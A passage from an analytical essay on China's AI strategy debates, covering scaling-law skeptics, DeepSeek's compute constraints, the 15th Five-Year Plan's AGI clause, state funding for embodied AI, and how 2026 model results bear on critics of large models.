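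In an essay written after R1's release, Li called the scaling law an empirical generalization from a few years of building large models and argued that people were wrong to treat it as an axiom. He wrote that for investors it was a bet on one technical route, and that steady improvement required exponential increases in inputs. Total compute grew nearly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula, an increase of that size lowers the loss by about 19 percent, and two more such reductions would take almost 5,000 times GPT-4's compute.

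Li expected such growth to stop eventually, as it had for the speed of airliners and computer processors. This is surely right, but it doesn't establish when growth will stop. In his own December review, Li noted that people had been announcing the end of Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, for many years while companies kept finding ways to extend it.

Li wrote that there was no basis for claiming that the scaling law had reached its end, and that artificial networks were still at least a hundred times simpler than the connections in a human brain. But he suspected that OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-5 was a sign of weakening returns. That guess became somewhat less convincing when the model came out that August.

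Li's main recommendation was to pursue efficient computing rather than as much computing as possible. He thought DeepSeek had opened a phase in which developers would improve AI mainly through better algorithms and system design, while adding compute more rationally. Hardware would still have a large role, since he expected running finished models to become the main source of demand for computing.

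Like Zhu, Li invoked Mao's phrase, but he replaced "fight" with "do" (你做你的、我做我的). He wrote that once China had caught up, it did not need to worry much about trailing the United States by a few months, and the two could compete to find the right research direction. Zhu had used the principle to argue for leaving the American route now, whereas Li applied it to a country that had already caught up on much the same route.

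A country that reaches AGI six months late loses little if AGI spreads through the economy gradually, as Li expected, but the delay could be decisive if the first AGI can quickly build better versions of itself. Li's relaxed view of the gap follows from his view of AGI. He called it a vague term and said that no single invention would bring it about suddenly.

Li's account of how DeepSeek differed from OpenAI is less convincing. He wrote that OpenAI went from general models to specialized ones, while DeepSeek was building general intelligence out of specialized parts, and he cited the mixture of experts as an example. But V3 is a general model, and DeepSeek trained its experts together on one general body of text. A router chooses among the experts for each token, leaving most of the model's parameters unused at any moment. The experts are not separate models for fields like medicine or law,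 and one may end up handling something as minor as punctuation.

Wu and colleagues came closer to saying that scaling was finished. They wrote that enlarging models could not be a sustainable path to AGI by itself, because computing is expensive and good text is scarce and might run out by 2028. They saw the field turning to further training after the main run, as with R1, and to giving models more computation when they answer. Both approaches can reduce the need for ever larger models and make the size of a single training run less important. But a developer with more chips can also do more of either, so competition over compute would continue.

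### Software or factories

Li also wanted China to make it a priority to build something better than Nvidia's CUDA software. Jiang's *Top scientist urges China to develop alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software* reports comments Li published in *Study Times*, the weekly of the Communist Party's school for senior officials. Li said that Chinese AI chips were comparable to Nvidia's as hardware, and that Nvidia's real strength was CUDA. He said DeepSeek had affected CUDA's position but had not completely bypassed it.

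He was much more optimistic about the hardware than his colleague Sun Ninghui, who had told legislators ten months earlier that the main Chinese computing chips were two to three generations behind. Even if a Chinese chip matched one of Nvidia's, better software could not make up for chips that have not been made.

### What DeepSeek meant for brain research

DeepSeek's success was awkward for scientists who wanted the state to fund brain research. A reporter from the Shanghai newspaper *Liberation Daily* asked the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming whether anyone still needed to study the brain, now that language models seemed more powerful in many ways. According to the interview summary in CSET's *Mu-ming Poo*, Poo praised DeepSeek as an example of China's strength in putting new technology to wide practical use. He predicted that language models and brain-inspired AI would converge within five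 years as the humanoid robot industry took off.

Poo set out his reasons more fully in an editorial, *Reflections on DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025). He called R1 a "1-to-100" development, meaning that DeepSeek had made very clever use of existing tools without inventing anything as fundamental as backpropagation or the transformer. He thought R1 was still within the framework of large language models. But he wrote that the speed of this development was a sign of the "imminent arrival" of AGI, and that improving algorithms could be much more attractive than following the scaling law.

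Poo thought brain research would help in two ways. As the demand for computing power reached its limit, developers would need more efficient algorithms and network structures, and the brain computes very efficiently. AGI would also need a body. He imagined a language model that did the reasoning, connected to integrated senses and a system for controlling movement. Brain research would then add to large models, and a robot built to this plan would need computing power for its senses and movement as well as for the language model.

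V3 is a reason to doubt that developers must study the brain much more closely to save compute. The model uses about 5.5 percent of its parameters on each token, much as only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at once. DeepSeek's engineers achieved this saving with an ordinary large model on Nvidia's chips. Neuroscience may have more to offer, but Poo named no mechanism that would cut compute further. He also had a stake in the matter, since officials were then drafting the five-year plan for the second phase of the China Brain Project, the national program in his field.

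Poo's criticism of Chinese research institutions may be more important for the alternative routes. He wrote that they had received a great deal of public money for AI and employed most of the country's AI researchers but seldom made discoveries of real impact, while a small private company with few academic honors had done better. BIGAI and the brain-inspired laboratories are institutions of this kind. Poo wanted more freedom for young researchers. If he was right, state funding alone would not produce a new route to AGI.

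Others disputed Poo's classification of DeepSeek. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, counted the company's work as original "0 to 1" innovation in comments that Huanqiu carried in May 2025. Li thought the distinction made little sense in AI, which has no clear line between zero and one, though he agreed that DeepSeek had not been the first to propose its methods.

An editorial in the *Beijing Cultural Review* went further and presented DeepSeek as a different path for AI. According to ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, it contrasted the company's "human-centered" approach with one driven by American technology capital. The contrast was about ownership and purpose, and developers can still rely on scaling to build an open, cheap model.

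### Liang Wenfeng on chips

Liang had more experience than any of these commentators in training a leading model with limited compute. He agreed with Zhu that Chinese innovators lacked confidence, and said that China had enough capital. But in the July 2024 interview he said that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek, and that the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips.

In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek raised about $7 billion from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI fund. The minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked on July 23. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May.

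In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang reports that, according to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to a difference in computing power. He mentioned both the restrictions on buying advanced chips and China's lower capital investment in AI. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

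Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. He therefore probably said something of the kind, though this doesn't confirm the wording. The minutes' main point is also consistent with what he said on the record in 2024.

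According to the minutes, Liang said that the largest AI models used about 800 billion parameters on each token, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced Chinese ones. Training a model ten times the size takes a hundred times the compute if the training text grows in the same proportion, as the Chinchilla work recommends. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model at that scale even if it spent all its new money on computing power.

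He also said that DeepSeek had matched the results of leading American companies, or come close, with about a twentieth of their compute, while trailing them by 12 to 18 months. Both can be true if he was comparing DeepSeek's results with what those companies could do a year or more earlier. In that case, part of the saving in compute would come from following other companies, and DeepSeek would lose that part if it took the lead.

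On hardware, the minutes support a different priority from Li's. Liang reportedly considered Huawei's newest AI system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and expected the software problems to be largely solved within a year. The main obstacle was that Huawei could not make enough of the systems.

The minutes also describe DeepSeek's expected path to AGI, which runs from written reasoning through AI agents and continuous learning to systems that improve themselves. Embodied AI comes last, after the earlier stages make it possible. World models, which predict how a physical scene will change, are peripheral. Zhu and others had put physical understanding at the center of their alternatives, but DeepSeek was still betting on language models and asking for more chips, even though it had done more than any other Chinese company to undermine the story of insurmountable barriers.

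## What the leadership chose, April 2025 to the Five-Year Plan of March 2026

In March 2026, China's planners included the search for AGI in a five-year plan, alongside instructions to develop large models, add computing power and make advanced chips. The leaders behind the plan don't publish their deliberations, so outsiders have to infer how the leaders judged the case for an alternative route from the experts they heard, the policies they issued and the projects they funded. On this evidence, the leaders chose to keep competing on compute despite the argument that China should stop, gave most of their attention to using AI in the economy, and let scientists try other routes as well.

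### The Politburo session of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Zheng helped found an AI institute in 1986 and started a Chinese competition for self-driving vehicles.

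Zheng's idea of AGI fits that career. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that Zheng thinks an AGI must sense its surroundings, act in them and adjust, as well as process data, whether it is dealing with objects or people. At a conference in July 2025, Zheng described a system that takes a high-level goal, breaks it into tasks, acts, and uses the results to continually refine its behavior. His view is close to what supporters of embodied AI want, though it doesn't settle how much compute such a system would need.

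The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), records that Zheng lectured and made suggestions, but not what they were. It covers Xi Jinping's speech at length. Xi told officials to face the gaps in China's AI directly. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and he named high-end chips and foundational software as the core technologies to master. He also asked for hardware and software that work together under Chinese control, and for overall planning of computing infrastructure. He said China's strengths were its data, its complete range of industries, its many uses for AI and its large market.

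The summary contains nothing about AGI, large models, embodied AI or brain-inspired AI. Xi could have favored one route in private, but his first example of a core technology was chips, which he probably would not have chosen if he thought China should avoid a contest over compute. The newsletter Sinocism read the session as more bad news for Nvidia in China, because the leadership was pressing for domestic replacements.

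Qian treats Zheng's invitation as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with China's leaders. The scientists certainly got a hearing, but Premier Li Qiang had put embodied AI in the government's annual work report seven weeks earlier, so Zheng may have been explaining a choice the leaders had made without him. Leaders also use study sessions to signal to lower officials and build consensus, as the scholar Yiyi Lu observed in a passage quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

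### AI Plus

The State Council followed in August 2025 with a detailed policy for the AI Plus initiative, which Li Qiang had announced the year before. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Officials want more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 they expect China to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

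Science comes first among the actions. The State Council wants researchers to build and use large scientific models more quickly, so that AI speeds up major "0 to 1" discoveries. The aim is to improve research in general. This might produce a new design for AI, but the action itself calls for large models, and the adoption targets are about how many people and companies use AI.

### The clause on AGI

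The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, has a section on models and algorithms. It encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI, and swarm intelligence. It also includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Qian translates as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence calls for developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and specialized industry models in parallel.

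The separate sentence on large models helps with the old problem of translating 通用人工智能. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), prefers "general-purpose AI" and notes that the Chinese term doesn't imply human-like intelligence. Qian argues that the planners must now mean something other than general-purpose large models, because they treat the two separately. Qian has the better case here, since China already had versatile chatbots in 2026 and would have had little reason to explore a path toward them. The planners still don't define the goal, and nothing in the clause commits them to human-level AI.

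The planners name large models separately, but that doesn't make the models a rival to AGI. Developers usually build agents and multimodal systems on large models, and many robots use them too. Earlier in the same section, the planners ask for better model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models, which amount to efficient scaling. They don't say whether large models will lead to AGI, so Zhu Songchun and Liang Wenfeng could each find support in the text.

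The AGI clause omits brain-inspired AI, although Beijing's city government had listed it among the "new paths" to AGI in 2023. The planners put it in a list of frontier research instead. At the end of an item mostly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, they ask scientists to build a "brain-like general intelligent system" (类脑通用智能系统). This item comes about as close to mentioning AGI as the AGI clause does, though Costigan calls that clause the closest in the plan.

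Qian thinks scientists probably shaped the wording, because it resembles things they had already said. Zhang Yaqin had spoken of swarms of agents producing collective intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had proposed reaching AGI by fusing general and specialist models. But the drafters could have found most of the language in earlier official documents. Swarm intelligence was already in the State Council's 2017 plan. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the industry ministry also asked for coordinated development of general and industry-specific large models in June 2025.

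In other chapters, the planners propose to give scientists more say over technical routes and to increase the share of national science funding for original and disruptive projects, including ones on which reviewers disagree. BIGAI or a laboratory working on brain-inspired AI could benefit. But the planners also promise more autonomy to the companies that lead state research projects, and China's top AI companies mostly build large models.

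### Compute and chips in the plan

The plan's chapter on AI begins with computing power, then turns to models. The planners want more high-performance AI computing, a national system for monitoring and sharing it, and lower costs for small companies. They also want the government to buy computing services and want companies to rent capacity.

The wording gives some idea of what they consider urgent:

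| Subject | What the planners want |
|---|---|
| Chips, foundational software and other core technologies | "Extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
| Very large AI computing clusters | A study of the case for building them (论证建设) |
| Large models | General-purpose and industry-specific models developed in parallel |
| Embodied AI | A new source of economic growth |
| AGI | Exploration of possible paths (探索) |
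| Brain-like general intelligent system | Construction (构建), as part of brain research |

The verbs are only a rough guide. "Construct" is stronger than "explore", but few people would conclude that the planners expect a brain-like general intelligence by 2030. The "extraordinary measures" for chips are better evidence because the plan also emphasizes chips elsewhere. The planners want factories to improve advanced manufacturing processes and companies to develop high-performance processors and high-density memory. They also list high-performance AI chips first among their areas of frontier AI research.

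None of the 20 indicators in the main table of targets is for compute or chips. The nearest are annual growth of more than 7 percent in research spending and a rise in the digital economy's core industries from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP. The planners gave numbers elsewhere, such as half a million base stations for upgraded 5G and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power. They may have left out chips because they don't know how many China will be able to make or buy, or because they don't want to tell Washington what they expect.

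Much of the compute policy aims to reduce waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, connects this to the American chip controls, explaining that many Chinese agencies and state companies run their own small data centers and compete for the same scarce chips. A state-backed think tank puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28 percent, against about 60 percent in the United States. Moving more work to large cloud companies would get more out of the same hardware. Li Guojie had complained of similar waste in 2024.

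Officials' advisers still saw a contest over computing power, even with better use of existing chips. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry that produced the cloud figures, published *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026) two months before the plan. The report describes competition over AI computing as entering a "gigawatt" stage, in which a single site may draw as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. It also describes foundation models as improving across the board, and embodied AI as a way for intelligence to move beyond the digital world. In August 2026, five months after the plan, an article in China Electronics News (2026) still listed inadequate computing power among the obstacles for Chinese AI.

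### The proposals of March 2026

The government released the plan in March 2026, when the National People's Congress and the CPPCC met. The Party's Central Committee had settled the main recommendations the previous October, so proposals made at the March meetings came too late to change the plan much and are better read as evidence of what advisers were thinking.

Zhou Hongyi of 360, who had favored specialized applications in 2024, now asked for more computing power for inference (running finished models). Lv and Zhu report in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* that Zhou expected an "era of billions of intelligent agents". He wanted Chinese chips designed for inference, and computing clusters close to industrial areas so that agents would respond quickly.

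This is a sensible way to use weaker chips, which are better suited to inference than to very large training runs. But Zhou's proposal would increase China's demand for compute, because agents generate a lot of text as they work.

Guo Yufeng, deputy general manager of the processor company Phytium, wanted the AI industry to shift from accumulating computing power to making AI pay for itself. He noted that Chinese products supplied less than 40 percent of the core hardware and software in high-end industrial control systems. He proposed replacing foreign products with new Chinese systems that include AI, starting in areas such as electric power and chemicals, and Phytium could expect to sell some of the chips for those systems.

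Wang Jian, an academician who founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs Zhejiang Lab, came closest to dismissing the race between China and the United States. He said in China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) that people should care less about it and more about which country's AI contributes more to the world. He thought China could contribute the most because its companies let anyone download their models.

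Wang's argument doesn't favor an alternative route, though. He pointed out that a company that releases a large model gives away the results of enormous spending on computing and electricity, and that this makes the gift more valuable than ordinary open-source software. On this view, China needs plenty of compute to give such models away.

Miao Wei, a former industry minister and a senior CPPCC member, gave a fuller account in the *People's Daily* on March 11, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao called generative AI only an important step toward AGI, which is compatible with Zhu's doubts about large models. But he also wrote that building computing clusters suited China's conditions, because good engineering could make up for weaker individual chips. He said the country had more than 1,590 exaflops of AI computing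 capacity in 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and if Miao's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that all the chips inside China equal about 1.8 million H100s.

In these reports, the advisers want more compute, better use of it or faster adoption of AI. None asks the state to replace large models with another design.

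### Where the money went

Miao also compared investment. By his figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending in 2026, mainly on data centers and their equipment. Leading Chinese AI companies had each spent around 100 billion yuan, or $14 billion, in 2025. On average, each of the four American companies would therefore spend almost 12 times as much as a leading Chinese one, though the figures cover different years and the Chinese figure may include more spending unrelated to AI.

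The largest funding figures for embodied AI come from *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It reports that Beijing set up a 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics and that Shanghai raised an initial 560 million yuan for a fund devoted to embodied AI.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One leading Chinese AI company | About 100 billion yuan in 2025 | Capital spending of all kinds |
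| National AI industry fund | 60.06 billion yuan in total | Investment in the AI industry |
| Beijing city fund | 100 billion yuan over 15 years | AI and robotics together |
| Shanghai city fund | 560 million yuan at first closing | Embodied AI |
| BIGAI | No comparable total | Zhu's "small data, big task" and related research |
| Brain-inspired AI | No comparable total | Scattered across brain science, chips and AI |

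If spent evenly, Beijing's fund would provide less than 7 billion yuan a year. Even if all of that went to embodied AI, it would be about a fifteenth of what one leading company spent in 2025. Shanghai's fund is smaller. BIGAI planned to employ a thousand researchers, and if each cost a million yuan a year, the institute would need about a billion yuan annually, a hundredth of the company's spending. The million yuan is an assumption, but the real figure would have to be many times higher for the institute's spending to approach the company's.

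The table mixes company spending, public funds and totals for different periods, so its figures can't be meaningfully added together. It also leaves out much of the state's support for compute, including separate investment funds for the chip industry. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes support that works through prices. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, so a Chinese system offered at 120 yuan would count as 96 and beat a foreign one at 100. Some data centers that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

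Some of the money for embodied AI may never arrive. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer point out that many local governments are deeply in debt and may be unable to support robot companies for long. Cities may also fund duplicate work, as they did with electric cars, although that wasteful competition helped China build a world-leading industry.

The leaders' spending fits a hedge much better than a change of course. If they had concluded that large models would never reach AGI, or that China couldn't win with them, it would be odd to offer so many incentives for building the computers that train and run them. Low spending on an alternative route would not by itself show that they think little of it, because its main attraction is that it should need fewer chips, and a few hundred scientists cost far less than a data center.

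BIGAI has gained standing, though it is not known to have gained funding. According to its brochure, *迈向通用人工智能*, it set up a national key laboratory for general AI with Peking University in 2023, with Zhu as director. In the same year it began a training program for AGI researchers with the education ministry's support. Beijing's government work report for 2024 mentioned Tongtong, the institute's humanlike agent. Such national recognition helps an institute recruit people and win grants, but it falls far short of a national mobilization like "Two Bombs, One Satellite".

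### Embodied AI as national policy

Embodied AI has broader state backing than any other approach that supporters present as an alternative to large models. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces how the approach spread from Beijing's measures of May 2023 to local plans, research grants and the national work report of March 2025. About ten provinces and cities then put embodied AI or robots in their own work reports.

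The city of Beijing's action plan of February 2025 sets targets of more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The 100 billion yuan is the target size of the industry, separate from the city's investment fund of the same amount. The plan also includes a robot "brain", a large model that interprets a situation and plans what to do, and a "cerebellum", a model that handles skills and movement.

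Hannas and colleagues find that AGI is one of the program's purposes. A 2024 grading guide from China's national standards library puts AGI at the top of its scale for embodied systems. A major Chinese conference on the subject concluded in 2025 that embodied AI was an important technical path to AGI. Many prominent scientists agree. Tan Tieniu, who advised legislators in 2018 to develop brain-like intelligence, has since called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

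The central planners give more practical reasons for backing embodied AI. In the Five-Year Plan, they group it with technologies such as hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G as future sources of economic growth. They want robots to do jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and companies to improve the robots' main parts and set up training grounds. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list AGI as one of five goals, after growth, coping with an aging population, military strength and exports. Their evidence for the AGI goal comes from a CAICT report and the computer scientist Zhang Bo, whereas the first two goals also match what the planners wrote.

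Scientists and officials can support the same work for different reasons. A robot that learns to work in many different factories would help the economy, and the data it collects might help researchers who are trying to build AGI. But when money is short, officials who want growth will pay for robots that can be sold soon, and they may lose interest in a design that needs 20 years of basic research.

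It is also doubtful that most of this program is an alternative route. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer write that Beijing has placed "a fundamentally different bet" from Washington and Silicon Valley, but they also explain that embodied systems typically use large language models for language and reasoning. In March 2025, robots from the Chinese company UBTech worked as a team in a car factory using a model based on DeepSeek R1. The industry ministry's 2023 guidance on humanoid robots called for a brain based on large models. If these developers had ten times as many chips, most would probably train a bigger model and expect it to work better.

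### Wuhan's social simulator

The project closest to Zhu's ideas is in Wuhan, a city of heavy industry and universities in central China. In November 2022, researchers led by Peking University opened an AI institute in one of the city's high-tech zones, with Zhu as chief scientist. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the institute's "large-scale social simulator", an artificial society in which software agents represent individuals and groups.

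The developers combine data about people, groups and public services to build a three-dimensional virtual city. Each agent acts according to its own values and reacts to the others, and their interactions produce citywide patterns. Officials could test a policy in the simulation before applying it to real people. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that the simulated population numbered in the millions.

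Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, presents the simulator as a value-driven form of AGI, fundamentally different from a language model that predicts the next token. In principle, an AI could learn from a simulated society much as a robot learns from a simulated kitchen. It would try something, see how others respond and adjust. It could learn about promises, queues or traffic this way without a large collection of human text.

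The simulator's other stated purpose is to help with government. Zhu told a forum in October 2024 that it could help manage very large cities, give early warnings and monitor the movement of people, and that it would let social scientists run experiments that are impossible in real life. These uses are easier to explain to a city government than AGI, and they could justify the project even if the AI never became general. They could also lead to much closer surveillance, since an accurate simulation would need detailed data about the people it represents.

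Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as a test bed for a nationwide system, but some of their evidence is weak. The slogan they quote about serving the whole country comes from Wuhan AI Research, a separate institute led by the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. They also cite a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation to confirm state backing, but the passage they quote asks for realistic simulations with many agents, which matches the project but would suit other applicants too. The evidence of support from Peking University and the local zone is clearer.

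The simulator is one experiment in a city that is also building conventional AI with large models and large computers. Wuhan's AI Computing Center hosts Zidong Taichu, the Institute of Automation's large model, and quadrupled in capacity between 2021 and September 2024. By then, it was reportedly serving 300 companies. Hannas and colleagues expected the whole city to have 30 exaflops in 2025, which would be about 2 percent of Miao's national figure. Most of the visible results are in industry.

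### How serious Beijing is about AGI

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party. He says officials have pursued it since 2017 through both frontier research and widespread use of AI, which support each other. Widespread use brings in money and political support, while research promises control over the most powerful systems. In a reply to op-eds by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, CSET researchers agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say the state has not reduced its pursuit of AGI and is investing in several routes at once.

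Johnson and CSET are right that a government can pursue AGI and apply AI in industry at the same time. The funding of BIGAI, embodied AI and brain research shows that Chinese officials see AI as more than a tool for factories. The AGI clause in the Five-Year Plan, which came out five months after Johnson wrote, gave his case support it had lacked.

Johnson's claim about priority is harder to accept. He writes that the State Council made "applied AGI" a national benchmark in the AI Plus policy, but the passages he quotes are about agents, smart devices, scientific models and services, and none contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. He also cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty, as a sign of what the Party-state believes, though a chief executive has commercial reasons to say so. If agents and large models count as AGI, almost any ambitious AI policy can be read as evidence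 of a plan to build it.

Costigan sees restraint in the same record. She notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 left AGI out, and thinks officials regard it as worth researching but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. According to the China Electronics News article, the government used the work report to call for faster adoption of AI agents and large-scale commercial use of AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one. AI has become far more important to the leadership, but few of those mentions concern AGI. Some influential Chinese figures say openly that AGI should come second. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, considers it more important to bring AI to everyone, and Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei wants AI to solve practical problems.

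Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which describes the leaders well. They know about AGI and have told researchers to look for it, but they have not organized the country around it. Their choices are much closer to Sun Ninghui's 2024 advice to concentrate on infrastructure and industrial use than to Zhu's proposal for a national AGI program.

But official language is a poor guide to how quickly Chinese AI will advance. Qian points out that laboratories can work on self-improving AI without calling it a path to AGI. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that learned from its own use of tools and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither presented this work as the self-improvement that American laboratories expect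 to lead to AGI, and both could describe it as part of China's drive to put AI to use.

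## How the argument fares against the models of 2026

By the end of 2026, large models had done things their Chinese critics thought they were bad at, above all in mathematics. The models still lacked some human abilities, and their success didn't rule out a better design. But the people building alternatives had achieved much less. BIGAI said its humanlike agent had the abilities of a young child, by its own standards, and a prominent brain-inspired language model had begun as an ordinary Alibaba model.

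### Mathematics and long tasks

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

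The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the result without knowing how the model found it. This weakens Zhu Songchun's objection that nobody can interpret a large model, at least in fields where a program can check the answer.

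The proofs came as open problems in mathematics were being resolved much faster than before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which is only a rough measure of importance. djbinder also checked whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

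Mathematical reasoning, which Zhu had listed among the weaknesses of large models, no longer seems to be one. In July 2026 he told Tencent Tech, in *中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (Don't Let "Musk Faith" Lead China's AI Industry Astray), that scaling was like giving a student a pile of exam papers in advance and doesn't produce general ability. The comparison is partly fair for benchmark questions, which can leak into training data, but it fails for a problem that nobody had solved, because there was no answer to leak.

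Causal reasoning is harder to judge, and a proof in pure mathematics is little evidence of it. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has more useful measurements. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models have since reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

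Most of METR's tasks involve software, and fixing a software fault requires reasoning about causes. The programmer guesses which line produces the error, changes it and sees whether the error goes away. A model that can do several days' worth of this work must be doing some causal reasoning, whatever its internal design. But causes are easy to learn in software, because an experiment takes seconds and the programmer can undo it. METR's results are much weaker evidence that a model can reason about causes in a kitchen or a hospital.

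The models of 2026 don't show that size alone was enough, either. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering, as DeepSeek did with R1. These models therefore don't refute Zhu's narrowest claim, that adding parameters to existing models can't produce AGI, though few developers rely on parameters alone.

Zhu's broader claim has held up less well. In a July speech, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (Zhu Songchun's 20,000-Character Speech, 2026), he described a language model as a statistical tool for matching patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. Even if this description is accurate, it no longer helps predict what the models can't do, because they can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for nearly 50 years.

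### What the results leave open

A large model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't improve at a job over months as a new employee does. Builders of language models recognize this gap too, and continuous learning is one of the stages on DeepSeek's reported path to AGI.

Physical skill is another gap. More than 200 robotics firms showed their products at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Yet at Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, people do about 80 percent of assembly by hand.

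The report describes China's advantage in robot hardware and supply chains as real and durable, but says China is weak in software, training and the control of hands and grippers. Limits on computing power affect these areas of robotics most. Supporters of embodied AI can fairly say that large models lack physical skill, but it doesn't follow that China could supply that skill with fewer chips.

People also still choose what the models work on. METR's testers set the tasks and decide what counts as success, and mathematicians posed VP ≠ VNP decades before a model proved it. Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI, made a similar point at a public discussion reported by Zhao (2026) in *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样“砸缸”吗？* (Would a Clever AI Smash the Jar Like Sima Guang?). Zeng said AI is a tool that doesn't yet deserve to be called an assistant, because it learns whatever it is told to, whereas a child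 asks why the lesson is worth learning.

How much this matters depends on what a country wants AGI for. Customers mostly pay for systems that do what they're told, and a system that sets its own goals is harder to control, so developers have good reasons not to build one. A model that needs people to choose its problems could still do a large part of a country's scientific and office work.

The complaint about efficiency is untouched, because proving a theorem doesn't reduce the data and compute that went into training the model.

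### Zhu's reply

Zhu gave his speech on July 19 at WAIC's "Thinkers' Forum", according to The Intellectual, a Chinese publication that published the text. This was four months before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, so he was responding to weaker models than those available in November.

His main reply to the progress of large models was that a useful system isn't necessarily a general one. He told Tencent Tech that large models had value as tools for conversation, writing and help with code, but that this didn't make them AGI or show that more parameters, data and compute would lead there. He also listed problems that developers of AI agents had to solve before moving from demonstrations to production, including accuracy, long-term planning and checking results.

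The logic is sound, and part of the list still holds. METR's figures suggest very fast progress on long tasks, but a 27-hour horizon means the model fails half of all tasks of that length. Few banks or factories would accept that failure rate without someone checking the work.

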